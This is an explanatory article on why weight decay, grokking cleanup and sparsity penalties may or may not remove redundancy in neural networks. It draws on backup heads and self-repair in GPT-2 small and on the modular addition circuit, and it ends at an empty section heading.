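# Weight decay, grokking cleanup and sparsity penalties as pressures against redundancy in neural networks

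## Background: circuits, weight decay and grokking

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, and training sets those values. Trained networks often have more parts than a given behaviour needs. This surplus, called redundancy, makes mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out which parts of a network carry out which computation, harder in practice. If two parts can do the same job, switching one off may change almost nothing.

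Several common training techniques push a network towards smaller or fewer weights. The most widespread is weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. In some small networks it also drives grokking, a late change in which the network replaces memorised answers with a general rule. Whether weight decay eventually removes a network's spare parts depends on the kind of redundancy.

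### Inside a language model

A neuron multiplies its inputs by adjustable values called weights, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple function, often one that replaces negative numbers with zero. The training loss measures how far the network's outputs are from the correct answers on its training examples. At each training step, an optimiser computes the gradient, which is how fast the loss would rise if each weight increased, and moves the weights in the direction that lowers the loss. The learning rate sets the size of the move. Researchers hold back some examples as test data to check whether the network can handle inputs it was not trained on.

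Almost all language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a list of numbers, the residual stream, at each token's position. Every layer reads from this stream and adds its output to it. Attention heads move information between positions. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) describes how a head reads the streams at the current and earlier positions, weights some positions more than others, and writes the information it gathers into the current stream. The other main components, MLP blocks, are layers of neurons that work on one position at a time. At the end, the model turns the stream into logits, one score for each possible next token. A higher logit means a higher probability, so the gap between two logits shows how much more probable the model makes one token than the other.

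A circuit is a set of weights and units that together carry out one identifiable computation. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, give the usual formal definition, in which the model is a graph with components as nodes and the flow of information between them as edges, and a circuit is a sparse subgraph responsible for some behaviour. Because every component adds its output to the same stream, a head in an early layer can feed a much later layer directly, and the number of possible routes grows quickly. The number of nodes depends on the choice of unit. The five models in their main comparison each have between 234 and 1,188 heads and MLP blocks, but between 229,376 and 350,208 neurons.

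### Weight decay, the L1 penalty and dropout

One way to apply weight decay is to add a penalty to the training loss:

total loss = training loss + (c/2) × (sum of all squared weights)

The constant c sets the strength. For a single weight w, the gradient of the penalty is c × w. If g is the gradient of the training loss and η the learning rate, a step of plain gradient descent becomes

w ← w − η(g + cw) = (1 − ηc)w − ηg

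The right-hand side shows that the penalty multiplies the weight by a number slightly below 1 before the ordinary training step. The other way to apply weight decay is to do this multiplication directly and leave the loss unchanged.

For plain gradient descent the two methods are the same, once the constants match. Loshchilov and Hutter (2017), in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, showed that they come apart under Adam, an optimiser that rescales each weight's step according to how large its gradients have recently been. If the penalty sits inside the loss, Adam rescales the shrinking too, and weights with a history of large gradients shrink less than the rest. Their variant, AdamW, keeps the shrinking out of the rescaling:

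w ← (1 − ηλ)w − η × (Adam's rescaled gradient)

Here λ is the decay strength, and every weight shrinks by the same proportion. This form matters most for language models because AdamW uses it. In *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap*, Li, Gai and colleagues (2026) still describe AdamW as the standard optimiser for pretraining, the long first stage of training on general text, though a newer method called Muon is challenging it.

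The same weight decay strength λ can mean two different things. Loshchilov and Hutter's formula multiplies each weight by 1 − λ, whereas *AdamW* in the PyTorch library multiplies it by 1 − ηλ, where η is the learning rate. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) calls the first convention independent and the second coupled. Multiplying the coupled strength by the learning rate gives the independent one. The grokking experiments use a strength of 1, which only makes sense in PyTorch's convention, because in the other it would multiply every weight by zero at every step.

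With a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay strength of 1, weight decay multiplies each weight by 0.999 at every step. A weight that the training loss does not maintain halves about every 690 steps, and after 10,000 steps less than a ten-thousandth of it is left. *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025) gives 0.1 as the typical strength in language-model pretraining, which at the same learning rate lengthens the halving time to about 6,900 steps. A useful weight settles at a nonzero value where the push from the training loss balances the decay.

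The L1 penalty adds the sum of the weights' absolute values to the loss instead of the sum of their squares, so it pulls on a small weight as hard as on a large one and tends to set many weights to zero. According to the survey *Sparsity in Deep Learning* (2021), these weights usually end up very small in practice, and engineers then remove those below a threshold. Dropout, introduced in *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors* (Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues, 2012), works on units instead of weights. In the original version, training omits each hidden neuron with probability one half every time it presents an example, so no neuron can rely on another being there.

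### Grokking and the modular addition task

Grokking is a jump to good test performance long after a network has fitted its training data. Power, Burda and colleagues first reported it in *Grokking* (2022), where they trained small transformers to fill in the missing entries of a mathematical table. Each number was an arbitrary symbol to the network, with nothing to indicate that 5 comes after 4. In their most dramatic example, the network trained on half the table for division modulo 97. Its accuracy on that half was close to perfect within 1,000 steps, but its accuracy on the other half barely moved until 100,000 steps and took nearly a million to catch up.

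The standard example since then is modular addition, in which sums wrap around like hours on a clock. The network receives two numbers a and b, each from 0 to 112, and must output the remainder when a + b is divided by 113. For example, 100 + 50 is 150, so the answer is 37. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, using the whole training set at every step. They used AdamW with a learning rate of 0.001 and a decay strength of 1. Training accuracy soon reached 100% while test accuracy stayed low. After around 10,000 steps, test accuracy also rose to nearly 100%.

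A network can get the training pairs right in two quite different ways. A memorising circuit stores the training answers and is useless on any other pair. A generalising circuit computes the answer by a rule that also works on new inputs. Nanda and colleagues took the trained network apart and found the rule. The network places each number at an angle on a circle, combines the angles of a and b by trigonometric identities, and gives each candidate answer c a logit built from terms of the form

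cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

where k is a whole number that sets how many times the numbers 0 to 112 wind around the circle. Each term is largest when c is the correct remainder. The network adds up terms for several values of k, which reinforce one another at the right answer and largely cancel elsewhere. Nanda and colleagues divided the training run into memorisation, circuit formation and cleanup, the last being the phase in which the memorising circuit goes away.

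Weight decay accounts for much of this in the modular addition networks. Nanda and colleagues saw no grokking without weight decay or some other restraint on the network, and weaker decay delayed it considerably. But Power and colleagues used Adam with no weight decay in their million-step run, so grokking doesn't always require it. That run probably had another source of pressure, because their standard set-up computed each step from a random batch of examples, and they found that this kind of noise helps generalisation. They also compared methods on a different table, the products of permutations of five objects. Weight decay was the most effective, requiring less than half as much training data as most of the alternatives.

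Grokking also depends on the training set-up, so it would be rash to assume that every network goes through it. In *Do Machine Learning Models Memorize or Generalize?*, Pearce, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2023) report that as weight decay gets stronger, the network goes from only memorising, to grokking, to generalising without delay, and finally to learning nothing. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) induced grokking on tasks with images, language and molecules, and eliminated it on mathematical tables.

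### Ablation and the heads that take over

Researchers find out what a part of a network does by ablating it, which means removing it and seeing what changes. The crudest method sets the part's output to zero, but later layers may depend on that output having its usual average value, so many experiments substitute the part's average output over a set of other inputs. Researchers find out when a part arose by running the same tests on checkpoints, which are copies of the model's weights saved partway through training. For instance, Li and Subramani extracted circuits from a series of checkpoints of the language model OLMo-2-1B.

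Researchers who ablate part of a network assume that the resulting damage measures that part's importance. The best-known case where this fails comes from GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied how the model completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". The correct next word is "Mary". Across such sentences, the model favours the correct name over the other one 99.3% of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56. Three heads, which Wang and colleagues called Name Mover Heads, perform most of the last step by attending to the correct name and copying it to the output.

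They then ablated all three at once, and the gap between the logits fell by only 5%.

The three heads do most of the name-copying in the intact model. Removing them reduced the behaviour by only a twentieth because other heads changed what they were doing once the three were gone. Wang and colleagues picked out the eight heads with the largest direct effect after the ablation and called them Backup Name Mover Heads. A backup is a part that contributes little to a behaviour until the part normally responsible is missing. Only four of the eight closely resembled Name Mover Heads in the intact model. Two others attended equally to both names and copied both, and the last two favoured the wrong name.

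Such partial recovery, in which later parts change their behaviour after an ablation, is called self-repair, and backups are only one source of it. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) studied the same task and traced 39% of the self-repair to two heads that normally lower the logit of a name that earlier heads have already predicted. Ablating the Name Mover Heads leaves less of a prediction to suppress, so the suppression weakens and the gap between the logits partly recovers. Neither of the two heads is a spare name-copier, so a small drop after an ablation does not by itself show that a network has a second part able to do the work.

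Ablation can also mislead in the opposite direction. Li and Subramani found that removing the heads and MLP blocks in one task's circuit hurt that task about as much as removing another task's circuit did. A large drop in performance may only mean that every task needs the removed parts.

Because of backups, testing parts one at a time is not enough to locate a mechanism. Wang and colleagues therefore required that a proposed circuit keep behaving like the full model when the same parts are removed from both. Their circuit of 26 heads, including backups, passed this test when they removed heads at random or by type. It failed when they searched for the worst combinations of heads to remove. For some of these, the logit gaps of the circuit and the model differed by up to 3.09, which is 87% of the gap's original size. The model very likely has other ways of compensating that nobody has identified.

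It is unclear why GPT-2 small has backups. Wang and colleagues thought training was unlikely to favour perfectly redundant parts. They thought it more likely that the parts differ over the full range of text but look redundant on one narrow task. They also suggested that dropout was responsible, since it trains a network to work with parts missing, but they did not test this.

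## Kinds of redundancy and the argument that training should remove them

Backups are only one way for a network to have more parts than a behaviour needs. Researchers use the word redundancy for at least five different things, and weight decay need not act on all of them in the same way:

- Copies are parts that compute the same thing while both are active.
- A distributed computation is spread over many units whose outputs add up. It may look wasteful, but the network needs all of the units in sum.
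- Backups, like those in GPT-2 small, step in when the main part is missing.
- A leftover memorising circuit still stores training answers after the network has learned a rule that produces them.
- Unused capacity does nothing on any input. It includes dead neurons, whose output is always zero, and directions in a weight matrix that carry no signal.

Each kind needs its own test, and each test can mislead.

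### Copies and distributed computation

The simplest measurement is single ablation, in which a researcher removes one part at a time, but it would rate duplicate components as unimportant. Kadem and Zheng (2026) point out in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* that if two components do the same job, removing either one has little effect while removing both has a large effect. The obvious remedy is to compare removing one part with removing two.

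Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, made this comparison for GPT-2 small's name-completion task and sorted each component's incoming connections into three patterns. In an OR gate, any one input is enough, so removing a single connection changes little. In an AND gate, every input is necessary, so removing one connection does about as much damage as removing two. In an ADDER, the inputs add up, so removing two connections does clearly more damage than removing one. Almost all the OR connections came from heads with the same function, as one would expect if those heads are interchangeable.

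The sorting relies on two searches. The first starts from a normal run and overwrites connections with their values on an altered sentence. The second starts from a run on the altered sentence and restores the normal values. AND connections should turn up only in the first search, OR connections only in the second, and ADDER connections in both. This works if the two searches return about the same number of connections. If the second returns many more, some ADDER connections appear only there and are labeled OR, so connections whose combined contribution the network needs are mistaken for redundant ones.

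Better searching also cannot settle whether two components are redundant when the answer depends on the metric. Transformer components add their outputs to a shared stream, so two perfect copies can behave like an ADDER. Suppose that two identical heads each add 5 to the logit of the correct token, and that no other token has a logit above 3. Removing one head lowers the correct logit from 10 to 5, which is still the highest. A researcher who measures accuracy would therefore conclude that the head was spare, while one who measures logits would see the correct logit halve and conclude that the model needs both heads.

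It therefore helps to measure similarity directly, by correlating the outputs of two units over many inputs or by comparing what their weights do. Wang and colleagues took the second approach with the three Name Mover Heads. They calculated what each head would write if it attended only to a given name, and checked whether that name was among the five highest logits. It was more than 95% of the time for all three heads, compared with less than 20% for an average head. This makes the three heads good candidates for active copies, at least on this task.

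But two units can be alike in one respect and opposite in another. GPT-2 small also has two Negative Name Mover Heads, which McDougall and colleagues later linked to self-repair. They attend to names much as the Name Mover Heads do, but they lower the logit of the name they attend to. Comparing attention patterns alone would make them look like copies of the Name Mover Heads.

A distributed computation shows the ADDER pattern, getting worse with each component removed. The cosine terms in the modular addition network are an example. Their values agree only at the right answer, so no term is a copy of another and the network needs several.

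Linear reconstruction can make a layer look more wasteful than it is. *Redundant representations help generalization in wide neural networks* (2021) applies this method to a network's last hidden layer, fitting the linear formula that best predicts the whole layer from a random subset of its neurons. If the formula explains nearly all the variation, the other neurons carry almost no extra information, but they may still be useful. Suppose that 100 neurons carry the same signal, each with a little independent noise. Any one of them predicts the others well, yet averaging all 100 cuts the noise to a tenth. *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025) attributes the better accuracy of wider networks to this kind of averaging over large, interchangeable subsets of neurons, known as clones.

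### Unused capacity and leftover memorisation

To find dead neurons, researchers run a large amount of text through a model and list the neurons that never produce a nonzero output. Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, tested the OPT models this way, from 125 million to 66 billion parameters, using more than 20 million tokens. In some layers of the largest model, over 70% of the neurons were dead. Dead neurons were concentrated in the first half of the network, and larger models had more of them. OPT suits this test because its neurons output exactly zero for any negative input. Many newer models use smoother functions, so researchers have to choose how close to zero an output must be to count as inactive.

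A neuron that is inactive throughout a sample may still be useful. Voita and colleagues noted that some of their dead neurons might respond to patterns too rare to occur even in 20 million tokens. Small samples are far less reliable. *Sharing Matters* (2024) reports that fewer than 10% of the neurons inactive on one example of a fact-recall task were inactive on all the others.

This matters for pruning, in which engineers permanently delete parts of a network, usually starting with the least important, and see how much it can lose before its performance drops. Pruning roughly measures total redundancy but doesn't separate the kinds. The estimate also depends on how the engineers rank the parts. If two copies each look unimportant when ablated alone, deleting everything below a threshold at once removes both, and the resulting damage makes the network look less redundant than it was.

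Singular value decomposition can help identify unused directions in a weight matrix. It splits the matrix into independent directions and gives each one a gain, the factor by which the matrix multiplies a signal in that direction. A gain near zero suggests an unused direction, but the direction can still matter if the signals arriving there are very large, since a gain of 0.01 applied to an input of 1,000 has the same effect as a gain of 1 applied to an input of 10. A direction with a large gain can also be unused if it never receives any input.

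A leftover memorising circuit is hard to detect from a network's outputs. The network can have one and still reach perfect accuracy on new examples, because the generalising circuit may produce larger logits. The test is to remove the general rule's contribution and compare accuracy on training examples with accuracy on new ones. In the modular addition network, this means subtracting the cosine terms from the logits. If the network then does better on training pairs than on unseen pairs, it is still storing answers. Training accuracy alone is not enough, because a cosine term that the researcher overlooked would also keep it high and could be mistaken for memorisation, but that term would help just as much on unseen pairs.

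### The self-repair formula

Measuring how far a model makes up for a lost part requires an estimate of what the part was contributing. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, used a head's direct effect, which is the amount that its own output adds to the logit of the correct next token, ignoring anything later layers do with that output. They then replaced the head's output with its output on unrelated text, which brought its direct effect close to zero. If nothing else changed, the logit would fall by the original direct effect. The difference is self-repair:

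change in logit = −(direct effect) + self-repair

In their example, a head has a direct effect of 0.5, but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2. The difference, 0.3, is the self-repair.

Rushing and Nanda found self-repair in several families of models, on ordinary text as well as special sentences, mostly among heads in later layers. The repair was incomplete on average and very uneven. For a single head, it could be close to zero on one token and exceed the head's direct effect on another, where ablating the head raised the correct logit.

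Like the negative heads, a step called layer normalisation can cause self-repair without any backup. Before computing its logits, a transformer divides the residual stream by a number proportional to the stream's overall size. Ablating a head often makes the stream smaller, so the model divides by a smaller number and the remaining logits grow. If S is the original divisor and S′ the new one, and no later head or neuron changes what it does, then

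change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × (original logit) − (S/S′) × (direct effect)

Suppose that the original logit is 15, the direct effect is 0.5 and S/S′ is 1.02. The first term is 0.30 and the second is 0.51, so the logit falls by 0.21. A 2% change in the divisor can therefore produce almost all the self-repair in the earlier example. Rushing and Nanda estimated that normalisation makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average across many layers, though they treated this as a rough guide.

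Some neurons, like the negative heads, cancel part of an earlier head's output. If a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron subtracts 0.7 in response, their net contribution is 0.3. Ablating the head removes both amounts, so the formula gives a self-repair of 0.7.

### Finding backups by removing the main heads first

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses a toy model to show why backups are hard to find. A main path writes the answer to the output, and a backup writes it only if the main path is missing. As long as the main path works, neither ablating the backup nor slightly changing its output has any effect. The same is true of a head with no function. To tell them apart, the researcher has to remove the main path first.

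Gong and colleagues did this in GPT-2 small. They ablated the three Name Mover Heads together and then scored each of the other 141 heads by how much its importance had grown:

score = (effect of ablating the head once the main heads are gone) − (effect of ablating it in the intact model)

The effect is the size of the resulting shift in the model's logits, with more weight on tokens to which the model assigns higher probability. Eight of the 141 heads are the backups that Wang and colleagues documented, so a good score should rank them near the top.

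The usual summary of such a ranking is the AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a randomly chosen backup head ranks above a randomly chosen non-backup head. Random ordering gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The 8 backups and 133 other heads form 1,064 pairs. Single ablation ranks the backup higher in about 640 of them, and the growth score does so in about 1,000.

| How the heads are ranked | AUC |
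|---|---|
| Effect of single ablation in the intact model | 0.603 |
| Best gradient-based score in the intact model | 0.665 |
| Effect of ablation once the main heads are gone | 0.758 |
| Growth in the effect of ablation | 0.941 |

The third row is much lower than the fourth because some heads matter whether or not the main heads are present. Subtracting the effect in the intact model rules these heads out. The result also depended on which heads were removed. When Gong and colleagues removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage at similar depths, the AUC fell to about 0.40. Holding layer normalisation's divisor fixed raised the AUC to 0.983, so layer normalisation was not responsible for the result.

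Because only 8 of the 141 heads are backups, a few false positives can fill much of the top of the ranking even with an AUC of 0.941. Average precision, which is more sensitive to this, was 0.557. Someone must also name the main heads in advance, so the method cannot find backups for an unidentified mechanism.

Whether these heads really switch on is a matter of dispute. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, changed the signal from two Name Mover Heads gradually instead of deleting it. They used a scale λ on which 1 is the normal signal, 0 carries no information about which name is correct, and −1 is the signal for the wrong name. If a backup switched on only once the signal was lost, its contribution would stay flat and then rise. For seven of the ten later heads that they could test, the contribution instead followed roughly a straight line:

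contribution = constant + γλ

The slope γ was negative for all seven heads, so each contributed more as the signal weakened. Five of the seven were labelled as backups. Ahmad and colleagues concluded that these heads already counteract the Name Mover Heads in the intact model, and that ablation merely reduces this opposition. But the five slopes were small, at most a seventh of the strongest negative head's. The extra measurements used to check the fit lay between the points used to draw the line, so they are better evidence that the response is smooth than that it is exactly straight.

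### The expectation as an argument

The idea that training should eventually remove spare parts rests on four premises:

1. Every weight has a cost.
2. Removing a spare part lowers that cost without raising the training loss.
3. Training lasts long enough for the cost to act.
4. Nothing else rewards the spare part.

Therefore, longer training and stronger weight decay should leave less redundancy.

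With weight decay, the first premise holds for any part with nonzero weights. But the penalty depends on how large the weights are, not on how many parts the network has. For a matrix, the sum of the squared weights equals the sum of the squared gains, so a direction with a gain near zero adds almost nothing to the penalty. Weight decay has little left to remove in that direction, even if the matrix is still much larger than it needs to be.

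Dead neurons fit the second premise very well. A neuron that never fires on the training data receives no gradient from the training loss, so only the decay acts on its weights. Likewise, if the main path works on every training example, the loss does nothing to maintain a perfectly dormant backup, and decay shrinks its weights. But weight decay may not reduce the number of dead neurons. If it shrinks all of a neuron's incoming weights and its constant term by the same factor, a negative total input stays negative and the neuron remains dead.

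The premise is false for distributed computation, since every unit is necessary. It is only partly true for copies, because removing one of two copies removes its share of the output. The loss then stays the same only if the other copy grows to replace that share.

Real backups are a harder case because they are not perfectly dormant. Gong and colleagues found that the eight documented backups together added 0.57 to the gap between the two names' logits in the intact model, and 1.68 after the main heads were removed. The backups may also be useful outside this task. Rushing and Nanda ran the model on more general text and saw backup heads copying names with nothing ablated. When they gave these heads the residual stream that the Name Mover Heads normally read, the backups began to copy names as well. They tentatively suggest that several heads respond to the same signal, and that the earliest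 one usually acts on it and cancels it for the rest.

If that is right, a component that serves as a backup on one sentence is the main component on another, and removing it would raise the training loss. This would also support Wang and colleagues' suspicion that the heads look redundant only when tested on a narrow task. The evidence is still limited, because Rushing and Nanda reported instances of the behaviour but did not measure how much the loss depends on it.

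The evidence is stronger for one of the negative heads, which contributes to self-repair without being a backup. McDougall and colleagues studied it across text like GPT-2's training data and found that it lowers the model's loss by reducing mistaken repetition. After "All's fair in love and", for example, earlier parts of the model predict "love" again, and the head suppresses that prediction, which leaves more probability for "war". This kind of suppression accounts for about 77% of the head's direct effect on the model's output. The head's part in self-repair appears to be a side effect of suppression that lowers the loss, so we should not expect weight decay to remove the head.

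The third premise is plausible where the training loss does not oppose decay. If the loss opposes it even slightly, longer training may not shrink the weight further, because the weight stays where the two balance. Stronger decay can still move that balance, so longer training and stronger decay are not interchangeable.

Dropout is the obvious challenge to the fourth premise, because Wang and colleagues suspected that it produces backups. But self-repair does not depend on dropout. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that other layers compensated for an ablated attention layer even in language models trained without it. Something else in training may reward this compensation, or it may be a by-product of components that serve other functions. Noise also rewards copies, because averaging over more of them makes the output more accurate.

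A leftover memorising circuit fits all four premises best. It uses its own weights, the general rule already gives the right answers on the training data, and the stored answers are useless on any other input.

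## What the cleanup phase removes and what it leaves

Modular addition is a good test of that prediction because researchers know the general rule well enough to subtract it and see what remains. Nanda and colleagues trained a transformer with a residual stream of 128 numbers, four attention heads and 512 neurons for 40,000 steps. It had no layer normalisation, so one cause of self-repair in language models is absent here.

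### How the network adds

For each whole number k that the network uses, called a frequency, let w = 2πk/113. The network combines the angles in four steps:

1. The embedding, a lookup table that gives each input number its own list of values, turns a into cos(wa) and sin(wa), and does the same for b.
2. The attention heads and neurons multiply these values and combine the products into cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).
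3. The output weights hold fixed values of cos(wc) and sin(wc) for each candidate answer c, and use them to form cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc).
4. The network adds up the results for several values of k, which gives the logit of c.

Only the second step is difficult, because it requires multiplying two inputs. The others are lookups and weighted sums. The network never has to divide by 113 and take the remainder, because adding 113 to a number rotates its angle by a whole number of turns. For example, 150 and 37 have the same angle.

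The network that Nanda and colleagues studied most closely used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. A weighted sum of the five cosine terms explained 95% of the variation in its logits. When they replaced the network's logits with this sum, the test loss fell from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸, so the remaining part of the logits had slightly raised the loss.

### The three phases

Nanda and colleagues defined two measures to track the rule and the stored answers separately during training. Restricted loss keeps only the five frequencies' terms and a constant in the logits, so it measures how well the rule would do alone. Excluded loss deletes the five frequencies, and on the training pairs it measures how well the stored answers would do alone. Deleting five frequencies should barely damage memorisation because it should involve all of them.

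| Measure | Memorisation (to step 1,400) | Circuit formation (to step 9,400) | Cleanup (to step 14,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test loss | high | flat | drops suddenly |
| Restricted loss | high | starts to fall | keeps falling |
| Excluded loss | falls | rises | levels off |
| Concentration of the weights on a few frequencies | roughly flat | rises slowly | rises sharply |

During circuit formation, the rule grows and the stored answers weaken, although the training and test losses hardly change. The sum of the squared weights falls throughout this phase and falls more steeply during cleanup, so Nanda and colleagues linked both phases to weight decay.

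The name "cleanup" is slightly misleading, because the stored answers have already lost much of their value on the training pairs when the phase starts, as the earlier rise in excluded loss shows. Cleanup mainly removes the noise that these answers add to the logits on other pairs. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, saw something similar in one run. The memorising circuit's contribution to the correct logit was already about zero while the test loss was still falling, and they suspected that the circuit's wrong answers on unseen pairs were still fading. The timing is approximate because their measure tends to understate memorisation.

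Later studies have made the first two phases look less distinct. Swaroop (2026), in *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking*, found that fully connected networks already encode much of the correct algorithm while they are memorising, and that grokking sharpens it. The early solution may also not be pure memorisation. Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla (2023), in *A Tale of Two Circuits*, trained a transformer on addition and found that, before grokking, its accuracy on unseen pairs was above chance and matched the share of those pairs that a network could answer by swapping the two numbers and looking up the result.

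He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, also describe three stages, but with one for memorisation and two for generalisation. They say weight decay prunes the remaining noise and refines the useful waves. The exact step numbers matter less because they depend on the set-up. The transformer in *ExPLAIND* (2025) reached perfect test accuracy on the same task at step 1,939.

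### What remains after 40,000 steps

Training continued for 26,000 steps after cleanup ended. In that time, weight decay alone, at the rate used here, would have shrunk a weight to less than a hundred-billionth of its size, so the training loss must have sustained any sizeable weight that remained. The finished network is therefore a fair test of the third premise, that training must last long enough.

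Little usable memorisation survived the cleanup. Excluded loss levelled off without falling again, so the stored answers did not come back. Nanda and colleagues also removed the ten directions in the neurons' output that the rule uses, a cosine and a sine for each of five frequencies. The loss rose to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 a network would get by giving all 113 answers equal probability.

#### The five frequencies

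Each of the five frequencies has a cosine that is largest at the correct answer, but any one cosine is only slightly smaller at some wrong answers. The frequencies therefore look more redundant than they are. The table shows the cosines for the correct answer and two wrong ones, extending an example from Nanda and colleagues to all five frequencies.

| Candidate answer | k = 14 | k = 35 | k = 41 | k = 42 | k = 52 | Sum |
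|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Off by 8 | 0.998 | −0.990 | 0.819 | 0.986 | −0.418 | 1.40 |
| Off by 16 | 0.994 | 0.962 | 0.341 | 0.945 | −0.651 | 2.59 |

At frequency 14, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998, almost as much as the correct one. Frequency 35 gives the same wrong answer −0.990, which offsets the high score. The two frequencies together still give a very high score to an answer that is off by 16, and frequency 52 lowers that score.

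With equal weights on the five waves, no wrong answer scores higher than 2.59, so the correct answer leads by at least 2.41. A single wave gives a lead of only 0.0015. For the correct logit to exceed every other by 10, one wave would need an amplitude of about 6,500, while five waves would need about 4 each. Larger amplitudes require larger weights, so weight decay favors keeping several frequencies.

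Removing any one of the five frequencies raised the loss significantly, as expected of a distributed computation. Accuracy alone might not reveal this. In the idealised sum, dropping frequency 35 cuts the correct answer's smallest lead from 2.41 to 1.44, but the correct answer still comes first every time.

Networks trained on the same task can end up with different numbers of frequencies. Four other runs with different random starting weights ended with three or four frequencies and a similar test loss. The number also depends on the training method. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) reports that networks trained in the usual way on addition modulo 31 needed an average of 6.7 frequencies to recover 95% of their test accuracy, while networks trained with a different learning rule needed 9.3.

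#### The neurons that share a frequency

Most of the neurons survived as well. For 433 of the 512, a simple formula in the sines and cosines of a single frequency explained more than 85% of the variation in output. Frequency 14 alone had 44 such neurons. If neurons that share a frequency all did the same thing, the network would contain many copies.

Neurons with the same frequency can differ in phase, the point at which their wave starts. In a study by He and colleagues, a fully connected network with 512 neurons was trained to add every pair of numbers modulo 23. Each neuron ended up with one frequency. Neurons that shared a frequency had waves of nearly equal size, but their phases were spread almost evenly across the full cycle.

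The mathematics is easiest for a neuron that squares its input. If its phase is φ and its output weights have twice that phase, as He and colleagues observed, its contribution to the logit of c is

[cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + φ)]² × cos(wc + 2φ)

which expands to

cos²(w(a − b)/2) × [cos(w(a + b − c)) + 2cos(wc + 2φ) + cos(w(a + b + c) + 4φ)]

The first term in the square brackets is the one needed for the rule, and it doesn't depend on the phase φ. The other two are errors that vary with φ. When the network sums neurons with evenly spread phases, the useful terms add up and the errors cancel. Two neurons with the same frequency but different phases are therefore not copies, and deleting one disrupts the cancellation.

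The network may not need all 44. With neurons that square their input, three evenly spaced phases would cancel both errors. The usual ReLU neurons, which replace negative numbers with zero, produce further errors that take more phases to cancel, so it is hard to say how many of the 44 are surplus.

Some evidence suggests that networks use more neurons for harder jobs. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports neuron counts from 500 training runs for each type of network. For addition modulo 66, frequencies 22 and 33 had far fewer neurons than the rest. Their waves are unusually simple, since frequency 22 repeats every three numbers and frequency 33 every two.

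#### Heads 1 and 3

Two of the four attention heads come closest to being copies. Whatever input number they attend to, heads 1 and 3 write almost the same thing into the residual stream, and what they write contains all five frequencies. Their attention, however, is opposite. If head 1 puts 0.7 of its attention on a and 0.3 on b, head 3 puts about 0.3 on a and 0.7 on b. Writing V(a) and V(b) for what either head would write about each number, their combined output is

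0.7V(a) + 0.3V(b) + 0.3V(a) + 0.7V(b) = V(a) + V(b)

Together, the two heads only amplify the signal from the embedding. One head that always attended equally to both numbers and had twice the output would have the same effect, so in that sense the network has one more head than it needs for this task. But neither head is a backup, because both are active and removing either would leave the two numbers with unequal weight.

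Nanda and colleagues tentatively suggested that this arrangement arises because weight decay keeps the embedding small and the network uses two of its heads to compensate. If this speculation is right, weight decay both removed the stored answers and produced the most obvious duplication in the network.

#### A sixth frequency and 79 other neurons

Some of what remains after cleanup is hard to classify. The embedding contains a sixth frequency that the later parts of the network hardly use. It resembles unused capacity, but weight decay should have removed unused weights long before step 40,000, so this frequency probably still has a small effect. The remaining 79 neurons do not follow a single frequency closely, and their role is less clear.

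### Why weight decay favours the rule

The stored answers and the rule both fit the training pairs. Varma and colleagues explained why one replaces the other by circuit efficiency, which is how large an output a circuit produces for a given total size of its weights. The usual training loss keeps falling as the correct logit grows, even after the network gets every training example right, so the loss pushes the weights up while weight decay pushes them down. A circuit that produces larger logits from the same weights is pushed up more by the loss and down less by decay, so weight gradually moves to it from the less efficient circuit.

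They checked the logic by simulating two lookup tables with trainable strengths. The general table had the right answer for every input, while the other was right on the training examples and confidently wrong on the rest. When the general table needed less weight norm to produce the same output but was slower to learn, the simulation showed grokking. When it needed more weight norm, the test loss never fell. When both tables learned at the same speed, the test loss fell along with the training loss.

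The rule should have the advantage when there is enough data, because a memorising circuit needs more weight for every extra training example and a rule that already gives the right answer does not. To test this, Varma and colleagues compared networks trained on random answers, which they could only memorise, with networks that relied almost entirely on the rule. Memorising more examples required larger weights to produce the same logits, while the size of the weights the rule required did not change with the amount of data. But these sizes varied considerably from run to run, and the most efficient memorising circuits needed smaller weights than some versions of the rule.

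There should then be a critical dataset size at which the two circuits are equally efficient. Weight decay favours the rule above this size and memorisation below it. Changing the strength of the decay should not move the critical size, because decay penalises both circuits at the same rate.

### Ungrokking and semi-grokking

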